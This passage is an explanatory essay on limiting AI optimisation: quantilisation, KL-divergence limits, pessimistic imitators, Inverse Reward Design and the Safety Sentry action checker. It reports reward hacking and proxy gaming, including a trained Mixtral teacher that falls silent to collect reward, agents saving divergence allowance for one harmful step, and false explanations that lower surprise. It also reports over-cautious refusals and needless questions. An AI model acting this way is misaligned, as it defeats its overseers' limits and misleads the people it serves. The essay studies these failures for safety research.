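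Carey also found cases where other strategies have better guarantees than quantilisation. If hidden losses are limited but hidden benefits are not, either full optimisation or plain imitation is better. If both are unlimited, only imitation has any guarantee. The blog post *When to use quantilization* argues that the last case best describes a fully general, autonomous agent, since even ordinary actions can have complex consequences. Quantilisation therefore seems better suited to limited tasks where doing somewhat better than people is enough.

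Carey tested the idea in three simulated games. In each, a person's recorded attempts served as the base policy, and the quantiliser learned to imitate the attempts with the best proxy scores:

- In Mountain Car, a car had to reach a finish line on a hill, but the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right. The full optimiser stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing.
- In Hopper, a one-legged robot had to move forward, but the proxy rewarded it for leaning forward. The full optimiser leaned until it fell over.
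- In Video Pinball, the designer wanted a high score without a known trick. The full optimiser used the trick, which was to trap the ball between two bumpers.

The quantilisers had better true performance than the full optimisers in all three games. Compared with imitation, a quantiliser with q at 0.01 did substantially better in Hopper, but the quantilisers did somewhat worse in the other two games. One of these was Video Pinball, the only game in which the theory gave a guarantee. This result doesn't contradict the theorem, because learning to imitate a small set of attempts introduces errors that the theorem doesn't cover. Still, the experiments give little reason to expect large gains over imitation.

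Repeated decisions are another weakness. If the desk robot quantilises every morning with q at 0.1, the chance of at least one sweep in 100 mornings is 63%, compared with 10% under the base policy. The problem is worse when a harmful plan has several steps and the agent quantilises each one separately. Three steps at q = 0.1 can multiply the plan's probability by 1,000. Carey avoids this by treating a policy for the whole episode as a single option.

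The base policy must also stay fixed. Suppose the owner updates the forecast to match the robot's behaviour, and the robot then uses the new forecast. The floor's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.01 in the first round, to 0.1 in the second and to 1 in the third. Each round stays within the limit, but by the end the robot is a full optimiser.

### Limits on KL divergence

A designer can also limit how far the agent's policy departs from the base policy overall. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which for an agent's policy π and a base policy β is

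KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a) ln[π(a)/β(a)]

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits. KL divergence is closely related to surprisal. If β is the human forecast, the surprisal of option a is −ln β(a), and its average over what the agent does is

−Σ π(a) ln β(a) = Σ π(a) ln[π(a)/β(a)] − Σ π(a) ln π(a)

Expected surprisal is the KL divergence (the first term on the right) plus the policy's entropy (the second), which measures how random the agent's choices are. A robot that always sweeps the papers onto the floor has zero entropy, so its KL divergence equals the sweep's surprisal, ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats.

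Subtracting the entropy helps only if the agent is as random as the forecast. In the earlier example, the owner can't predict the filing order of 40 sheets of paper. A robot that files them in a random order has a KL divergence of zero, but one that always files them alphabetically has a divergence of 110 nats, 16 times that of a robot that always sweeps them onto the floor. As with surprisal, the limit therefore has to apply to results that matter to the owner.

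A KL limit also controls individual options less tightly than quantilisation, because it caps only an average, while quantilisation caps the increase in each option's probability. An agent under a KL limit can therefore use the whole limit to make one bad option more likely. The quantiliser with q at 0.1 has a KL divergence of ln 10, or 2.3 nats, and chooses the floor 1% of the time. An agent that maximises speed with the same 2.3 nats chooses the floor about 10% of the time, and could choose it 43% of the time if its score favoured the floor strongly enough.

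The agent can also leave its allowed divergence unused at most steps and use it all at one, because the KL divergence of a whole run is the expected sum of the divergences at each step. Suppose a designer allows an average of 0.01 nats a step over a 700-step run. If the robot follows the base policy exactly for 699 steps, it has 7 nats available at the 700th, enough to raise the floor's probability to 1. A separate limit of 0.01 nats on that step would hold that probability to about 0.8%.

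### A limit tied to a learned imitator

When developers reward a language model for good answers, they often add a KL penalty for departing from the original text-predicting model. That original model, the base policy, is only a learned imitation of the people whose behaviour the developers trust.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, argue that limiting an agent's divergence from an imitator of a trusted person can fail to keep the agent close to the person. Suppose the person would never sweep papers onto the floor, but the imitator can't rule it out and gives it a probability of 0.001. The imitator can still be an excellent model of the person, since the person's KL divergence from it can be as low as 0.001 nats. A robot that always sweeps papers onto the floor has a divergence of 6.9 nats from the imitator, but an infinite divergence from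 the person.

Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator. Such an imitator considers every computer program that might describe how the person behaves. It gives shorter programs more weight at the start, shifts weight towards those that predict the record well, and averages their predictions. The argument has four steps:

1. Take any program that fits the record, such as "file the papers in the drawers".
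2. Choose a simple event that has never happened, such as the fire alarm ringing. Write a second program that behaves like the first until this event, then does whatever scores best on the agent's objective.
3. The record can't distinguish between the programs, because they have made identical predictions so far. The second program has less weight only because it is longer. If it needs Δ extra bits, it has at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first.
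4. After the alarm rings, the imitator therefore gives at least that much weight to optimising the objective. An agent can switch to full optimisation for a total KL divergence of at most Δ bits.

The extra length includes descriptions of the objective, the event and the target score, plus code to search for a policy. If this took 20 bits, the imitator would assign the switch a probability of at least about one in a million, and a limit of 14 nats would allow the switch. Twenty bits is only an illustration, but the description of the objective may be very short, for instance "add up the rewards".

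More training data hardly helps, because it rules out only switches triggered by events already in the record, and there are always others. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to happen for the first time grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to companies developing self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

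The theorem shows that dangerous policies can exist within the limit, but an agent still has to find one. The theorem also relies on Solomonoff induction, a form of Bayesian prediction that no computer can carry out exactly. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, but they regard the result as a warning that more careful and open-minded imitation doesn't remove the problem.

Switching to another measure of distance doesn't easily solve the problem. Total variation distance, for example, measures how much probability moves from some options to others. With a limit of five percentage points, the desk robot could raise the floor's probability from 0.1% to 5.1%. It could also raise the probability from zero to 5%, so the limit would fail even with a perfect imitator. A finite KL limit at least rules out any option the base policy gives zero probability.

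### The teacher that stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a real language model, Mixtral. They had it play both teacher and student in a conversation, and trained the teacher's side to get positive replies from the student. A second program scored how positive each reply was, from 0 to 1. The conversation ended after 256 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

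The original Mixtral model served as the base policy. The researchers had earlier tried an ordinary KL penalty, but a sufficiently rewarding strategy outweighed it. They therefore capped the agent's total KL divergence from the base policy over the whole conversation, using limits of 10 and 20 nats.

With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more replies and therefore more reward. Ten nats weren't enough to make silence reliable, but the teacher still used most of them to make it more likely.

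The teacher used much of the allowance in the first few turns, when silence was improbable under the original model. After several empty turns, that model also predicted more silence, so staying silent used very little more of the allowance.

The limit of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly say nothing after a remark such as "I didn't want to bother you". They conclude that the trained teacher was probably much further from human behaviour than from the imitator.

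Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared pairs of conversations and preferred the original teacher to the 10-nat teacher in 84.7% of cases and to the 20-nat teacher in 88.7%. When the researchers made the conversations longer but kept the total allowance the same, the teacher was silent at least as often with 10 nats and more often with 20. They therefore advise developers to consider the total KL divergence instead of the divergence per token, which falls as the conversation gets longer.

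The experiment showed an agent using a modest allowance to settle into simple behaviour that people would rarely show. The teacher's silence was not catastrophic, and the experiment involved only one model and a crude reward. It also didn't test the theorem's claim that high-scoring policies tend to be simple.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with a pessimistic one. It keeps a set of the most plausible hypotheses about the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks for help.

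Suppose the imitator has two hypotheses about how the owner's assistant clears the desk. Both fit every morning so far, but they disagree about what happens when the fire alarm rings for the first time:

| After the alarm | Drawers | Shelf | Floor | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hypothesis (90% of the weight) | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | |
| Second hypothesis (10% of the weight) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 | |
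| Ordinary imitator | 0.81 | 0.095 | 0.095 | |
| Pessimistic imitator | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.95 |

An agent tied to the ordinary imitator can make the floor certain for 2.4 nats. With the pessimistic imitator, no finite allowance is enough.

If the pessimistic imitator's set of hypotheses includes the correct one, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. Every ratio in the KL formula is then at least as large as it would be with the person's real policy, so the limit is at least as strict. The designer can raise the chance that the set includes the correct hypothesis as high as they want by having the imitator keep less plausible hypotheses too.

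The robot needs help when plausible hypotheses disagree, but not just because an action is surprising. If every hypothesis gives the shelf a probability of 0.099, for example, the robot can occasionally use it without asking.

The agent needs someone to be available to answer when it asks. An earlier result shows that the sum over all time of the cube of the probability of asking is finite. The probability can therefore be 10% or more at only a finite number of steps, though that number might be large. The limit on the agent's behaviour also keeps it from using methods that are too different from what people do. Cohen and colleagues expect the agent to perform decently better than humans under this limit, but they have no plan for achieving the best possible performance.

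Nobody has tested the proposal on a language model, because the ideal version takes too much computation. Several models trained separately might stand in for the set of hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, because all the models might miss the same possibility.

### Caution about unfamiliar outcomes

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), Cohen and Hutter had earlier applied pessimism to the consequences of actions. Their agent keeps a set of plausible models of the world and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward across them. It can also defer to a mentor, either a person or a policy already known to be safe.

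If one plausible model predicts that a sweep will ruin the papers, the desk robot judges the sweep by that model. The robot is cautious when it is uncertain about the result, so it could avoid something its owner fully expects, or do something surprising if every model predicts a good outcome. Such an agent learns slowly about new methods because it avoids trying them, and depends on its mentor for experience it would not risk getting itself.

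Uncertainty about the objective can have a similar effect. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a designer's reward function as evidence of what the designer wants, instead of as a complete definition. In the paper's example, a designer, Alice, programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it only on dirt and grass, then sends it somewhere that also has lava. Her reward function has no penalty for lava, so a robot that takes the function literally drives straight through the lava.

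Their method assumes that Alice chose a reward function that produced good behaviour in the places she had in mind:

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ e^(β × true value of the resulting behaviour in the test area)

A higher β means the robot assumes Alice is more likely to write a good reward for the test area. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer which true rewards are likely. Since the test area had no lava, a true reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it would have led to the same behaviour there. Alice's choice therefore provides no evidence about lava, so the robot remains uncertain about it.

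Uncertainty alone doesn't make the robot avoid lava. Suppose the target is worth 10 points and every square costs 1. The direct route has four squares, two of them lava, and a detour has eight. Three values for a square of lava are equally likely:

| Value of each lava square | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −14 | 2 |
| 0 | 6 | 2 |
| +10 | 26 | 2 |
| Average | 6 | 2 |

A robot that maximises the average still drives through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combine the inference with risk-averse planning. For instance, a robot that compares worst cases takes the detour because its worst case is 2, compared with −14 for the lava route.

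Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their method in a simulated grid called Lavaland. A robot that interpreted its reward literally went through the lava, while a robot that used their method, and so was uncertain about the intended reward, went around it. They also tested a case of reward hacking, in which some squares looked like grass to one sensor and like the target to another. The literal robot went to those squares, but the uncertain robot went to a target that both sensors recognised. In harder versions, the designer hadn't given the robot a label for lava, and it had to work from raw sensor readings. They report that their method substantially outperformed literal interpretation.

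This method makes a robot cautious about any feature whose value the test area left undetermined. A desk robot tested only on desks with paper would avoid pushing a laptop, even if its owner had never imagined that it might push one. But it would be just as cautious about a harmless new feature, such as a desk mat, and might refuse to clear the desk because of it. The method also assumes that Alice considered everything in the test area. If the shortest route there had crossed lava and she had still forgotten to penalise it, the robot would have taken her reward as evidence that lava was acceptable.

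The robot could ask about the lava instead of going around it. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues discuss how a system might recognise when to ask. They retell a parable about an army's image classifier that seemed to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. All the Soviet tanks had been photographed on sunny days and all the American ones on cloudy days, so the classifier had learned to recognise brightness. A better system would detect that it had no pictures of Soviet tanks on cloudy days and ask for clarification.

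One approach is to keep every hypothesis that fits the examples and ask for a label that will rule some of them out, such as the label for an American tank in sunshine. Taylor and colleagues warn that existing methods rely on strong assumptions, often that the set of hypotheses is very simple or that new examples resemble the old ones. Neither assumption holds for an agent working in a complicated world.

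### Explaining a surprising plan in advance

An agent that predicts its plan will surprise its owner can also explain the plan first. The explanation changes the owner's expectations, so the agent doesn't have to change its plan to fit them, as it would in explicable planning.

If the drawers are locked and the shelf is wet, for instance, the robot could explain this and say that it will lay the papers in order on a clean sheet on the floor. The owner is then less likely to think the robot has broken down.

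This design uses surprise itself as the trigger, so it is the most direct use of the proxy. But an explanation doesn't prevent harm on its own. Papers laid out in a fire exit, for example, would still be a hazard after a clear explanation. The robot also has to wait long enough for the owner to object, and the owner has to understand the consequences.

A false explanation, like the false promise to tidy the drawers, would reduce surprise just as well as a true one. The robot would also say nothing before doing harm that the owner expects. In practice, explanations would take up the owner's attention, and a robot that explained every unusual movement would soon become a nuisance.

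### Executing, asking and refusing

*Safety Sentry* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) describes a program that checks each action of a language-model agent before the agent takes it. The program can allow the action, refuse it or ask the user, because some actions are acceptable only if the user really wants them. Many similar checkers classify actions only as safe or unsafe.

The conditions for asking don't include surprise:

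- The request leaves out important information, such as the amount of a payment.
- The user may not have the authority to request the action.
- The action has a large effect that nobody can reverse.
- The request could refer to more than one thing, such as two files with the same name.
- The action depends on something that the agent hasn't checked.

Safety Sentry refuses actions that its rules treat as unacceptable even if the user wants them, such as leaking data to an unauthorised recipient or destroying audit records. It may ask about a large payment that the user makes every month, although the payment surprises nobody, and may allow an unusual request without asking if the request is small and clear.

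The program gives each of the three decisions a probability. If refusing has the highest, it refuses. Otherwise it executes the action when

P(execute) / [P(execute) + P(ask)] ≥ τ

and asks if the ratio is lower. The operator sets τ between 0 and 1. With probabilities of 0.6 for executing, 0.3 for asking and 0.1 for refusing, the ratio is 0.67, so the program executes at τ = 0.5 but asks at τ = 0.7. The best balance between the two kinds of error came at 0.78 for a service that stores passwords and at 0.38 for a customer-support service.

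Chen and colleagues trained a small language model on 7,767 examples and tested it on another 1,436. About half of all the examples came from agents working in real office software, and the rest from existing collections. Two language models labelled them using a list of 14 rules, and the researchers resolved disagreements and checked the whole test set. The other models in the comparison had no special training:

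| Checker | Correct decisions | Forbidden actions refused | Needless questions | Missed questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Sentry | 91.0% | 92.7% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.7% | 82.1% | 13.5% | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.8% | 52.0% | 8.3% | 27.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.6% | 61.0% | 3.7% | 57.8% |

DeepSeek-V3 rarely asked the user about actions that needed no confirmation, but it executed more than half of the actions it should have asked about.

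Safety Sentry's advantage comes partly from its training on examples labelled by the same rules as the test. On an email service not included in its training, its accuracy fell to 85.4%, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 80.8%. It asked needless questions about 16.5% of the actions that should have gone ahead, compared with 11.5% for Claude, but missed fewer necessary questions. When the researchers varied the agent it was checking, it missed between 5.5% and 14.7% of necessary questions.

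The right decision can also depend on the user. Chen and colleagues tested examples where a note about the user's preferences should change the answer, such as a note approving a routine task in advance. With the notes, Safety Sentry's accuracy fell from 88.4% to 87.0%, and Claude Opus 4.7's fell from 72.5% to 56.5%. In a separate test, Safety Sentry's accuracy fell from 87% to 81% when the notes were contradictory or out of date. For example, a desk robot might throw away old envelopes because its owner once allowed it to, even though the owner has since changed their mind.

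Even a low rate of needless questions adds up. If an agent takes 20 acceptable actions and each has an independent 5% chance of triggering a question, the agent has a 64% chance of interrupting the user at least once. Chen and colleagues warn that frequent interruptions teach people to approve requests without reading them, including the most serious ones. The check also adds 1.57 seconds to the 3.75 seconds that the agent needs for each action.
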